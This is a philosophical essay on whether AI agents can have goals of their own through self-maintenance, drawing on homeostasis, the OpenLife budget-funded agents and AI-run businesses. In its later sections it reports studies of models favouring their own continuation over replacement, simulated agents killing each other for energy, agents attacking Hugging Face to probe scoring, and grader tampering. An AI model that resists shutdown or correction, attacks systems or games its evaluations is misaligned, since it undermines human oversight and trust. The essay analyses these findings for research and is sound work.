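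Mossio and Bich's contrast between a thermostat and a human body also applies to simulated agents. If a programmer lowers an agent's set point for food from 10 units to 2, the agent can do as well as before, because it can't starve. An animal whose set point was lowered in the same way would waste away while its drive to eat stayed low.

Keramati and Gutkin's model can represent a smaller mistake of this kind. It calculates reward from how food tastes but updates the body's state according to what the food contains. This explains why animals work for saccharin, which has no calories. Such a mistake can harm an animal because its body needs calories.

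A physical robot falls between these cases. If it is programmed to keep its battery at 2%, it will soon run flat, so the right set point depends on more than the programmer's wishes. But a robot with a flat battery, like the electricity control centre in Nave's example, stops working without falling apart. Overheating may permanently damage the robot's motors, but this shows only that they are fragile, like a vase, unless the robot's activity normally maintains them.

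Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke proposed a stricter standard in 2009, with two principles for designing artificial agents. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, restate them:

- *Autonomy*: The agent should generate and sustain its own identity under precarious conditions.
- *Adaptivity*: The agent should steer away from the limits of its viability, as in Di Paolo's account.

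Together, the principles are supposed to give an agent a point of view from which its actions can succeed or fail.

The machines do much better on adaptivity than on autonomy. Di Paolo's robot responds to a disturbance, and an agent that learns to reduce drive can act before one occurs. But adaptivity in Froese and Ziemke's sense concerns the viability of an autonomous system, and none of these machines is autonomous. The homeostat's wires, the robot's simulated body and the network's weights all last without regulation. The set point in such a system is a target the designer chose, though the system may pursue it in flexible ways the designer didn't foresee.

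Kiverstein and colleagues concede that engineers have found it difficult to build agents that physically sustain themselves. They favour an alternative that Di Paolo proposed in 2003, in which a robot's patterns of sensing and moving sustain one another as habits do. His robot from 2000 does this to a small degree. Its way of approaching lights keeps its units within bounds, and its connections don't change while the units stay there, so it keeps moving the same way. If the pattern broke down, the robot would lose only that habit.

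Kiverstein and colleagues also hope to use the free energy principle to model autonomy and adaptivity. They distinguish synchronizing pendulums, which we can describe as predicting each other, from systems that choose actions by their expected effect on future free energy. Their example of the second kind is a simulated bacterium that learned to follow a chemical gradient. They discuss an objection by Miguel Aguilera and others, who argue that the mathematics excludes systems with interactional asymmetry because it applies only to those that interact symmetrically with their surroundings. Even if Kiverstein and colleagues can answer this objection, their example shows only how to model adaptive behaviour. Someone would still have to build a machine whose existence depended on such behaviour.

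### Bounded goals and runaway behaviour

A set point affects what a machine does whether or not it is a real need, so AI safety researchers can be interested in homeostasis without settling the philosophical question. One of their worries is that a system might pursue a single quantity without limit. An agent rewarded for every coin it collects always gains from another coin, whereas the animal in the example is worse off after its fifth unit of food.

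*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues that homeostatic goals are safer because they have an optimal zone. Once a system is in that zone, it has nothing more to gain, which reduces the incentive for extreme behaviour. Having several such goals should also help, because a surplus in one doesn't make up for a shortage in another, just as extra food doesn't make up for a lack of water.

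A system with a need wants only a limited amount of something at any one time, but it can go on wanting it indefinitely. An agent that must have 10 units of food every day has a reason to build up a store, guard it and look for a second supplier in case the first one fails. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* treats homeostasis as an open-ended objective for this sort of agent, in the hope that it will lead to active exploration. A designer could also limit the store, but would still have to anticipate every other precaution the agent might take.

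There is also evidence that AI systems can be surprisingly bad at following bounded goals. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024, last revised November 2025), Pihlakas tested agents in a small grid world. In the simplest task, agents collected food, while in the homeostasis task they lost points for having too little or too much of it. Pihlakas trained three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms in several configurations and tested the language model GPT-4o mini with only one trial per task.

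| Agent | Collecting food | Keeping food within a range |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 |
| Best trained algorithm on each task | 19.88 | −90.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 |

These scores are for layouts that changed between training and testing. With a fixed layout, the best trained algorithm on the homeostasis task reached −72.91, still far below the hand-written rules. So agents that were excellent at collecting food did about as badly as chance when they also had to stop at the right time. The scores don't distinguish overeating from undereating. The hand-written rules did well, so the task itself was easy enough.

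In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025, revised February 2026) removed the grid to test whether language models could manage the regulation alone. In each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add to a level that also rose or fell at random, and it lost points when the level was more than 10 units from the target. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten times each.

Both models largely succeeded with one level. With two independent levels, they often did well for a while and then drove one level far beyond its target. In the most extreme run that Pihlakas and Kuriakose show, GPT-4o mini kept the first level within a few units of its target while adding increasingly large amounts to the second, up to 325 units in a single step. By the end, the second level was almost 11,000 units above its target of 100.

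This behavior lost the model far more points than it gained, even though it looks like greed. The model earned one point for each unit it added and lost ten for each unit by which the level differed from the target. Late in that run, it was gaining about 320 points a step and losing more than 100,000. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several possible explanations, including that the model copies the pattern of its recent actions or falls back on a general habit of maximizing. Copying would explain why the amounts rose by five units at a time.

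Both models date from 2024 and were small even then, so we can't infer from the results how current models would behave. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also selected their examples to illustrate types of failure and didn't report how often each type occurred. But the study shows that writing a bounded goal into a prompt doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour. The safety argument assumes that the system acts on its set points.

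### Concern for others and the off switch

Man and colleagues raise the danger of self-interested machines, asking of robots optimized for self-preservation, "what could possibly go wrong?" They repeat Man and Damasio's 2019 answer, which was to give such machines more feelings so that the machines could understand others' self-interest and have empathy.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes an experiment in which two agents each had to maintain homeostasis to survive. Agents that could only observe their partner's condition showed no care for the partner. They began to help only when the partner's deviation from its set points counted as part of their own drive.

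This supports the proposal only in part. The agents had needs and could observe their partners' needs, but this wasn't enough to make them help. They helped because the two drives were connected, and a designer could add or leave out that connection. An agent connected to one partner would also have no reason to help any others.

The opposing argument is that a machine with a need to continue has a reason to resist being switched off. A system without needs may also have such a reason, because it can't finish a task while it is off. But that reason lasts only until the task is done, while a recurring need keeps giving the machine a reason to stay on.

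How strong a reason a drive-reducing agent has to avoid being switched off depends on how its designer represents the off state. If the agent's internal levels keep falling while it is off, being off resembles starvation, and the agent will learn to avoid it. If the levels freeze, an agent at its set points loses nothing by being switched off, and might even prefer it because its levels could no longer drift. A designer can therefore remove the incentive to avoid shutdown by changing how the program treats the off state.

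If a machine satisfied Froese and Ziemke's principle of autonomy, its parts would decay when its activity stopped for long, so switching it off could destroy it. The argument from stakes implies that only such a machine has goals of its own, and it is also the kind of machine that being switched off would harm most.

Defenders of homeostatic goals think unbounded goals are more dangerous. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs using concave utility functions* argues that an agent whose rewards add up without limit may resist or reverse people's attempts to correct it, and recommends homeostatic goals partly for this reason. The argument is plausible for changes to a set point that leave the agent's needs satisfied, but weaker for shutdown, which may leave them unmet. Pihlakas plans to test whether agents let others change their objectives but hasn't yet reported doing so.

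## AI agents that pay for their computing or change their own training

None of the machines with homeostatic set points had to do anything to stay switched on, because someone else paid for the electricity. An AI agent that had to earn the money for its own computing would stop if it earned too little, so its activity would help to keep it running. In 2026 a group of artificial-life researchers in Japan tried this with real money.

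### Six agents on a budget

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six AI agents that had been running for about twelve weeks by mid-June. Two used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used GPT-5.4 and one used a small model on a local machine. The agents had memory files, tools and internet access, but no assigned task. The first agent was called sami.

The researchers built the agents on OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent at regular intervals even if nobody has sent it a message. The model keeps no memory between sessions, so OpenClaw starts each session by giving it text files that describe the agent's identity and how it should act. The agent can rewrite these files. Background programs sort the agent's records into a network of short statements and prune the network.

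Each call to the model costs money, which the program deducts from a budget. Masumori and colleagues call this a metabolism and treat an exhausted budget as death. They say this makes persistence normative, meaning that events can be better or worse for the agent depending on whether they help it continue.

At first the program woke sami every five minutes, and each waking cost a few cents. Most of the daily budget went on wakings during the night, when sami did little except read its files and go back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves, so the agents could slow their spending when money was short, a simple form of regulation. The agents also changed strategy when something failed. For example, they wrote fewer posts after people dismissed their mass posting as "slop".

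The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, which ran out before any of them earned enough to keep going. From 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. Around its 79th day, sami compiled its essays into a short book, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5. Masumori and colleagues describe this as the first income an OpenLife agent earned on its own, outside any task they had assigned. At that price, sami would have had to sell three copies a day to replace the allowance.

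They give two reasons for the shortfall. The agents weren't yet good enough at sustained work that they had chosen for themselves, and they have almost no way to earn money online, since websites use phone checks and puzzles to block non-human users. Masumori and colleagues also observe that a model that competently solves the problems it is given is much worse at finding problems whose solutions would help it persist.

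### Whether each agent had its own $600

Masumori and colleagues don't say whether the $600 and the $15 a day were for each agent or for all six. Blog posts under sami's name suggest they were for each agent. *$600 to Live* (sami openlife, 29 March 2026) gives $600 as sami's own budget for thirty days, and *What $15 a Day Buys You* (samiopenlife) gives $15 as sami's daily allowance. If the other five got the same amounts, the six agents started with $3,600 in total and later received $90 a day.

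The posts are less reliable about totals. *What $15 a Day Buys You* multiplies $15 by 58 days to get $870 in costs, although the allowance had begun only about two weeks earlier. samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* puts the budget at $30 a day, and samiopenlife's *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost* gives the same total for 75 days. If the researchers' figures are per agent, they come to only about $1,200 by mid-June.

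The posts also mention $50 from an early client for whom sami built a bot. This may be consistent with the researchers' claim about the first income, if they counted the bot as an assigned task. The two payments together came to only about a twentieth of that $1,200.

The allowance also made running out of money a temporary problem. *What $15 a Day Buys You* reports that if sami overspends, it stops until the budget resets at seven the next morning. The researchers had already shown that they would step in to prevent a permanent stop.

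### Removing the instruction against self-preservation

OpenClaw's standard instructions describe the agent as a personal assistant with no independent goals, and tell it not to pursue self-preservation, replication, resources or power. They also encourage it to stay silent unless someone addresses it. In late April the researchers removed these instructions and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". They replaced the labels "Assistant" and "User" in the agents' transcripts with "Self" and "Other".

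The share of spontaneous messages rose steeply after the change. Masumori and colleagues count a message as spontaneous if nobody had written to the agent in the previous fifteen minutes. But a model told that it is a living thing may simply write as one would. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate what emerged from what they prompted, particularly because they made several other changes during the run. They also didn't hide the project's purpose from the agents, and they created accounts and repaired failures for them.

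Masumori and colleagues also found that each agent's self-directed writing became easier to distinguish from the others', which they call individuation. Individuality in Barandiaran and colleagues' sense requires a system to set itself apart from its surroundings by its own activity. Differences in writing don't meet this requirement, because two copies of a program that keep separate diaries will also come to differ.

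They say they haven't created artificial life, and they claim "neither closure nor autopoiesis" for the agents.

### Breaking even

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define the point at which an agent funds itself. Over some period, such as a week, its expected revenue E[R] must be at least as high as its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C(model calls) + C(tools) + C(servers and storage) + C(payment fees) + C(failed attempts)

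They use this condition to define the second of four levels of independence:

1. A *tool-assisted* agent can carry out long tasks, but a person or company supplies its accounts, computing and money.
2. An *economically self-sustained* agent controls its own funds and breaks even, but it still depends on a particular host or account.
3. A *replication-persistent* agent can also continue through copies of itself when one copy stops.
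4. A *fully self-sovereign* agent can also revise its strategies, tools and code as conditions change.

OpenLife's agents revise their own files and tools, but they would have stopped running without the allowance, so they don't reach the second level. Safety researchers test whether models can copy themselves to other machines. This ability differs from self-maintenance for the same reason that copying did in the program soup.

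The levels measure how far an agent depends on a sponsor, not whether it maintains its parts. An agent could break even without repairing anything. It could also break even while paying prices for model calls that don't cover the developer's training costs, in which case the developer's investors would be subsidizing it.

Qu and colleagues argue that self-sovereign agents are a near-term possibility, but they accept that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. They mention an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. That doesn't show that the agent broke even unless we know what the posts cost to produce. Qu and colleagues also say that researchers lack good tests that measure revenue and cost together.

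The startup Andon Labs began with an AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office and moved on to stores and cafés within a year (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). Its agent Luna, which uses Claude, has run a store in San Francisco since April 2026, with a budget of $100,000 and an instruction to make a profit. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), the store had taken in about $20,000 after five months and had spent about the same on the AI alone. The revenue would have paid for Luna's computing but left nothing for rent, stock or wages.

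etailment reports that just over $60,000 of the budget remained. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* instead has the store "down $62,000" after four months. Someone may have confused the money left with the money lost, but the store was losing money on either figure.

Luna relies on people for more than money. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while an employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to look up the policy, and people reviewed and carried out the recommendation. The employees formally work for Andon Labs.

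A café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona has done no better. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, Mona's model calls cost at least as much as the café takes in.

Agents do far better in simulations. In *E-Commerce Bench*, which tests 18 models on running an online shop for a simulated year, GPT-5.6 Sol turned 100,000 into 1,431,425, although it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Epoch AI's page on *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated test by Andon Labs, which scores models by their bank balance after a year of running a vending machine, with difficult suppliers and customers who demand refunds. These tests suggest that current models can budget and bargain over long periods. But Mona's café has to attract its customers, whereas the researchers who build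 a simulation decide how many customers it has.

None of these real agents covers the full cost of its business, but one may soon, particularly as computing gets cheaper. Even if an agent broke even, it would still be unclear what it was maintaining.

### What an agent's activity maintains

The table lists what an OpenLife agent such as sami depends on. The agent uses a model that another company hosts.

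| What the agent depends on | Does it decay? | Who renews it? | Is the agent's activity needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not through use, though the disks that store them eventually fail | The model's developer, which can keep copies | No |
| Running code | It doesn't wear out, but it can stop working when other software changes | Mostly people, though the agent can build some missing tools | Partly |
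| Memory files | They don't wear out, but they go out of date | The agent and its background programs | Yes, to keep them current, but not to keep them in existence |
| Accounts and money | Websites can close accounts, and model calls use up the money | The researchers, apart from the agent's small earnings | Hardly at all so far |
| Hardware | Yes, over years | Chipmakers and data-centre technicians | No |
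| Power | The processors use it up immediately | Electricity companies | No |

Electricity and money aren't constraints in Montévil and Mossio's sense, because the processes they support use them up. A payment account is a constraint, since it channels payments and remains afterwards, but the balance in it is more like a cell's store of sugar. So even an agent that earned its whole budget would only have secured a supply of resources, and to be self-maintaining it would still need parts that maintained one another.

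If sami did nothing for a month, its weights, code and files would stay the same, and it would spend none of its balance. When the program woke sami every five minutes, the waking used up its budget. A bacterium, by contrast, would fall apart if it stopped all activity at its ordinary temperature. OpenLife's "metabolism" therefore makes activity expensive, but the agent doesn't need to be active to keep its parts intact.

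The memory files come closest to closure. One describes sami's identity and another sets out its policy for how to act. The identity file affects how sami rewrites the policy file and can stay unchanged during the rewrite, and the policy file does the same when sami rewrites the identity file. Each file therefore seems to be a constraint on the production of the other, as closure requires.

An organizational theorist will want to resist this conclusion, since two text files are unlikely to be an organism. The best reply is that the files don't depend on each other to last. Rewriting keeps them up to date, but if it stopped they would stay as they were. Montévil and Mossio have in mind constraints that wear out and need replacing, as enzymes do. If their formal definition doesn't exclude the files, a theorist can add Di Paolo's requirement of precariousness.

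### Buying upkeep

The audit might seem unfair to agents, because animals rely on others too. Worker bees feed their queen, and most people buy food someone else has grown. If an agent pays for its electricity and repairs with money it has earned, we might say it maintains itself the way people do.

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes a system in which agents earn cryptocurrency and use it to pay directly for processors and power, creating "closed loops" in which they can maintain themselves without people handling their money. But a loop of payments is different from closure of constraints. In Xu's system, the owners of the hardware register it and sell time on it, and they would presumably still have to repair it when it broke, although Xu writes that machines need only electricity.

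The comparison with animals also leaves out what happens after the purchase. A person who buys bread digests it, and their cells use the material to build new proteins and membranes. An agent that buys an hour of computing gets the use of a machine that people have built and cooled, but it does not turn what it bought into parts of itself.

People sometimes pay others to repair their bodies, as with a dental filling or a kidney transplant, but the rest of the body still maintains itself. An AI agent that bought all its upkeep would be more like a patient whose every organ was a device serviced by a hospital.

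Montévil and Mossio's requirement of direct dependence also counts against treating paid maintenance as self-maintenance. If sami pays a company that pays a technician who replaces a disk, the working disk depends on sami's earning only indirectly, through several other processes.

An agent can still help to keep itself in existence by buying upkeep. For example, it could own the only server that stores its files, check the disks for errors, order a replacement when one is failing, tell a technician which disk to change, and pay for everything out of its earnings. If it stopped doing this, the server would eventually break down and the files would be lost. The agent would depend on its own activity even if nobody had threatened to delete it.

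Such an agent would maintain itself at least as well as a candle flame, and unlike the flame it would respond to signs of damage. Whether its disks had functions of their own would depend on whether we counted the technician's work as part of the agent's organization. One way to approach this is to compare the technician to an animal's symbiotic partner. Some aphids need bacteria inside their bodies to make nutrients for them, and the bacteria can't live anywhere else. Under the strict definition of closure, such partners form one system.

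An agent and its supplier could form one system only if the supplier needed the agent too. A supplier with millions of customers doesn't need an agent that spends $15 a day, but an AI company depends heavily on revenue from its models.

### Training is not repair

An agent might help train its underlying model as well as pay for the computer it runs on. Training produces the model's weights, so helping with it seems closer to self-production than paying a bill does, but changing weights is different from maintaining them.

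Using a model doesn't wear out its weights, because the processor reads them without changing them. A cell makes new enzymes because the old ones break down, and the new ones have to do the same job. Training, by contrast, changes the weights so that the model will do something different. The old model also still exists if the trainers saved a copy.

Suppose a model writes practice problems and grades the answers, and a training program uses the grades to produce new weights. The old weights affect this process, which leaves the saved copy of them unchanged. By Montévil and Mossio's definition, they are a constraint on the production of the new weights, so the new weights depend on them. But the old weights don't depend on the new ones. Closure requires the dependences to form a loop, and these form a chain from each version to the next.

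Mossio and Saborido closed a similar chain for reproduction by treating the parts of parents and offspring as instances of the same trait. A theorist could try this for successive versions of a model, but it would be harder to justify. A foal's heart does the same job as its mother's, whereas trainers make a new model hoping it will do things the old one couldn't.

Training could sometimes be a kind of repair. Qu and colleagues note that systems that try to improve themselves can get worse at things they used to do well. A system that detected this and retrained itself would be restoring a lost ability. But its own training would have caused the loss, and it could have avoided the problem by leaving its weights unchanged. A cell has to keep replacing its enzymes because they break down even when it does nothing to them.

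Many systems described as self-modifying don't change their weights. One of the best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, a coding agent that edits its own program and tests the new versions on programming problems. It changes the tools and instructions around a model whose weights stay fixed.

OpenLife's agents are another example. A background program prompts the model to write an assessment of how recent actions turned out, and revises the policy file when the same lesson recurs. Masumori and colleagues chose to store these lessons as text that the agent can edit, rather than as changes to the weights. Another program builds tools the agent lacks. These changes may help an agent earn more, but nothing would have broken down without them.

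### A company whose models pay for their successors

AI companies already use their models to help make new ones. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic cautioned that it had used its own models to rate who was leading. The figure also doesn't measure how much of the research would stop without Claude, which we would need to know to say that the next model depends on it.

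According to figures published by OpenAI and reported in Fortune (2026), by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, about the same as sami's budget for a month. OpenAI also acknowledged that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people.

The agents in these companies don't cover their own costs, but each company might be a better candidate for self-maintenance. Customers pay to use its models, and it spends the money on researchers, processors and electricity to train the next model, which brings in more money. If the money stopped, the staff would leave and nobody would repair the servers. The company's organization would therefore break down without its activity, whereas sami's files would remain intact even if sami did nothing.

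Obsolescence also matters for the company in a way that it doesn't for a single model. An old model's weights don't degrade, but its ability to earn money can decline if customers leave for a competitor's better model. The company then has to train a replacement to restore its income.

This circle also occurs outside AI. A bakery sells bread and uses the money to replace its ovens, but an oven doesn't become a self-maintaining system because sales of its bread fund its replacement. Similarly, having a function in an AI company doesn't give a model an organization of its own.

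The model that earns the money also benefits little from it, because its earnings pay for a successor and the company may withdraw the old model when the new one is ready. The old model is a little like a Pacific salmon, which dies as a result of reproducing, though a salmon maintains itself until then.

In a stronger version of the proposal, models would do more of the work. A model that earns money affects the next model only through a long series of payments and purchases, whereas one that writes training problems or grades answers affects the next model's training directly. If models also designed the training, ran the data centres and arranged the repairs, the company would need few people, and its models would help maintain nearly everything they relied on.

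Even then, the company would struggle to meet the definition of closure. The most obvious problem at present is that its employees do much of the work that keeps it going, but the company doesn't produce them. It recruits and pays them, while their bodies maintain themselves. Investors also supply money that the models haven't earned. Replacing the employees and paying off the investors would solve these problems but leave the company dependent on chipmakers, power stations and customers.

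Montévil and Mossio ascribe closure to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints. If indirect dependence counts, that set includes a chipmaker that relies on orders from AI companies, as well as the chipmaker's own suppliers. It might then include much of the economy and the people who work in it. The AI company might still stand out on their graded measure, the tendency to closure, as a region where dependences are denser, but someone would have to decide how to count them. If indirect dependence doesn't count, the set excludes the chipmaker, but it also excludes the circle of payments that made the AI company look self-maintaining.

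## What goals these accounts would assign to an artificial system

On the organizational account, today's AI agents have no goals of their own, because they don't maintain the parts they depend on. Mossio and Bich think closure outside the living world is highly unlikely, but the account still implies what goals an artificial system would have if it achieved closure.

### From closure to particular goals

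Bich identifies a self-maintaining system's basic goal with the conditions of existence that its own organization influences. A tree's goals, for example, include keeping its leaves in the light but not keeping the sun shining, which the tree needs but does not influence. The basic goal of an artificial system with closure would therefore be to keep its own organization going, as far as its activity could affect that.

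Any goal other than self-maintenance would be intrinsic only if it helped the system maintain itself or belonged to a further pattern that sustained itself, such as a network of habits. Suppose someone owns a factory that makes and replaces all its own equipment, and sets it to make chairs. If the factory trades the chairs for the metal it needs for repairs, making chairs helps to maintain it, so the goal is both derived from the owner and intrinsic to the factory. If people stop buying chairs but the owner's instruction stands, making them uses up metal without bringing any in, and it is then only the owner's goal.

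A language model's training objective is also derived, because how long the model's weights last doesn't depend on how well it predicts text. A user's instruction to an agent is derived too, however skilfully the agent carries it out. Bich borrows a distinction from Jonas, who said that a feedback mechanism taken by itself can *serve* a purpose without *having* one.

### Which system has the goal

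To say what would count as continuing, we have to know which system is closed. Imagine an agent that translates manuals for the company that trained its model. It keeps files about its customers, and its old server will fail within a year. The company asks it to recommend one of four plans:

- *Carry on*: Leave the present session running on the old server until it fails, when the files will be lost.
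- *Move*: End the session now and start another with the same files on a new server.
- *Retrain*: Replace the model with a new version that can't use the files. A buyer will take over the new model if the company fails.
- *Rent*: Stop training models and use a rival's. Only this plan will save the company from bankruptcy.

None of the candidates in the table is known to have closure. The table gives the goal each would have if it did.

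| Closed system | Basic goal | Plan that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Running instance | Keep this session going | Carry on |
| Agent with its memory | Keep the files in existence and in use | Move |
| Line of models | Keep producing successors | Retrain |
| Company | Keep the business and its staff together | Rent |

Two observers who knew everything about the agent's behaviour could still disagree about which plan was good for "it". A system with closure can also contain another, as an animal's body contains cells. If several of these systems had closure, each would have its own norm under the theory, with no ranking among them, as with a cancer cell and the patient.

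Bich's requirement of regulatory control might rule out one candidate, a line of models. He accepts that ecosystems might have closure, but on his revised account they aren't teleological unless they also regulate themselves. The same seems to apply to a line of models, since the company decides when to train the next version and nothing in the line itself adjusts the process.

*Artificial Id* (2026) argues that when an agent's memory persists across tasks, safety has to be a property of the whole persisting system, because what the agent remembers shapes what it does later. This is a good reason to study the agent together with its files, but files can shape behaviour without depending on it to preserve them.

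We can't settle the matter by asking the agent either, because closure depends on what maintains what. The OpenLife agent sami rewrote one of its own files as a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". That wording suggests an agent that lasts through many sessions, but it doesn't establish closure across them.

### Two reasons to avoid being switched off

An agent might avoid being switched off because it has a report to finish. Under the argument known as instrumental convergence, which AI safety researchers have long made, staying in operation helps with so many goals that agents will tend to preserve themselves whatever their goals are. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) identifies a gap in this argument. An agent can have several goals, and what helps with one may hinder the others. Staying on might help the agent finish the report but conflict with its goal of doing as its user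 asks.

Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes the self-preservation that researchers have seen in tests to agents pursuing goals when they have tools and are aware of their situation, rather than to a survival instinct. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that values continuing for its own sake can look the same from outside as one that continues only to serve other goals, and proposes measuring how tightly an agent's internal states are linked. The hypothesis is that the links are tighter in the first kind of agent.

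Changing the situation is a simpler way to tell whether an agent resists shutdown only to protect its task or also to preserve itself for its own sake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an agent may have no further use for staying in operation once its task is complete or another system can take over. An experimenter could therefore let the agent finish its task, or give the work to an equally good replacement, and then announce the shutdown. An agent that was only protecting the task should stop resisting. The test is harder to run when the task is open-ended, such as earning as much money as possible, because the task is never complete and the agent has to believe that the replacement will do just as well.

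Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a related test on 23 models. They told each model that it was the current system and asked whether a candidate with slightly better scores should replace it. They then gave the model the same scores but told it that it was the candidate. Across 1,000 scenarios, they counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when told it was that system, but replacing the current system when told it was the candidate. The rate was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and over 40% for most models.

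Concern for the task doesn't explain these reversals, since the scores were the same both times. The reversals aren't good evidence of concern for a lasting self either, because a single sentence in the prompt changed which system the model favoured. A model that tends to argue for whichever side it is assigned would produce the same result. Migliarini and colleagues also found less bias when they described the successor as a continuation of the model.

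An agent that resisted shutdown after finishing its task might still not have continued existence as a norm of its own. Its developers could have trained it to preserve itself, and that goal would be as derived as any other they gave it. To find out whether the norm is the system's own, an observer has to stop the activity that supposedly maintains the system, keep everything else the same, and see whether the system's parts deteriorate. Behaviour can also hide a need, since a bacterium that swims away from sugar still needs sugar.

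### A simulated struggle for energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a simulated 30-by-30 grid based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which simple agents gather resources. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gained 50 by reaching an energy source. Agents could share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill others and take their energy. The prompt did not give them the goal of surviving, though it did say that an agent would die if its energy ran out.

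In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no energy sources. In some trials, the researchers added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game." In another experiment, they told an agent to fetch treasure within 20 steps, either by a safe path or across poison that they said would soon kill it.

| Model | Attacked: standard prompt | Attacked: "game" prompt | Complied: safe path | Complied: poison |
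|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there may have been only six trials in each condition. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in five of six trials.

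The treasure experiment doesn't separate the two reasons for avoiding death, because a dead agent can't bring back treasure. The models that always complied made only about half as much progress through the poison as on the safe path, so the poison may have stopped them before they reached the treasure. If so, refusing to enter didn't make the task less likely to succeed.

The agents had no assigned task, so their attacks are better evidence of some other motive. Masumori and Ikegami call this a genuine survival instinct and suggest that the models picked it up from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to survive. That is plausible, and it would also explain why GPT-4o behaved so differently when one sentence presented the situation as a game. But an agent's energy was only a number in the simulation, and the model's weights were the same after the agent "died". On the organizational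 account, these agents reproduced how people reason when their survival is at stake, although the agents had nothing at stake themselves.

### Goals in systems that maintain nothing

These accounts may seem irrelevant to someone who wants to predict what an AI agent will do. A chess program does not maintain itself, but the best way to predict its next move is to assume that it is trying to win. Harmful behaviour doesn't require self-maintenance either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how an evaluation's scoring worked.

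An organizational theorist can accept that such systems pursue goals. The theory is meant to explain whose standard a system succeeds or fails by, and the chess program's standard comes from the people who wanted it to win. This reply is reasonable, but it means that anyone worried about what an agent will do needs another theory of goals.

The reply also leaves some goals unclassified. Suppose an agent tampers with the program that grades it. The agent's goal isn't intrinsic, because a better grade doesn't maintain the agent. It isn't clearly derived either, because nobody built or used the agent to tamper with grades. A theorist could call the goal derived because training rewarded high scores, but then "derived" would mean only that something outside the system caused the goal. A thermostat's function, by contrast, is derived because someone wants a warm room.

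### The same goal for everything

The account also seems to give a bacterium, an oak and a self-repairing factory the same uninteresting goal of continuing to exist. Bich's appeal to regulatory control partly answers this objection.

On his revised account, an organism sets priorities, such as feeding, resting, growing or reproducing, and activates the processes each one requires. It can also make mistakes and correct them. On the earlier account, nothing a system did while still alive could count as a mistake.

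Organizational accounts explain the variety of things organisms do, but only as different means to the same end, self-maintenance. A theorist could reply that the end differs too, because each system maintains a particular organization. A factory that survived by becoming a warehouse might not have survived as the same system. But this reply requires a way to tell how much a system can change before it becomes a different one, which is especially hard to say for software that rewrites itself.

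If an artificial system could have a network of habits that didn't depend on a living body, those habits could also give it goals that have little to do with survival.

García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, thinks organizational accounts cannot justify assigning even the dull goal. Like Corti, he doubts that they can specify norms for a system, whether they rely on closure of constraints, self-determination or autonomy.

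### Whether dependence on people would make such a system safe

Masumori and colleagues suggest that dependence on others could make an artificial system safer if its basic goal is to continue, a goal that might seem dangerous to anyone who wanted to switch it off. OpenLife's agents rely on budgets, websites, human oversight and recognition from other agents, so to continue, they have to stay on good terms with whatever supports them. The researchers propose treating alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people want, as compatibility between what different parties need to persist. They hadn't seen the agents try to seize resources or escape their controls, but they add that this doesn't guarantee safety, since people monitored the agents and could stop any of them.

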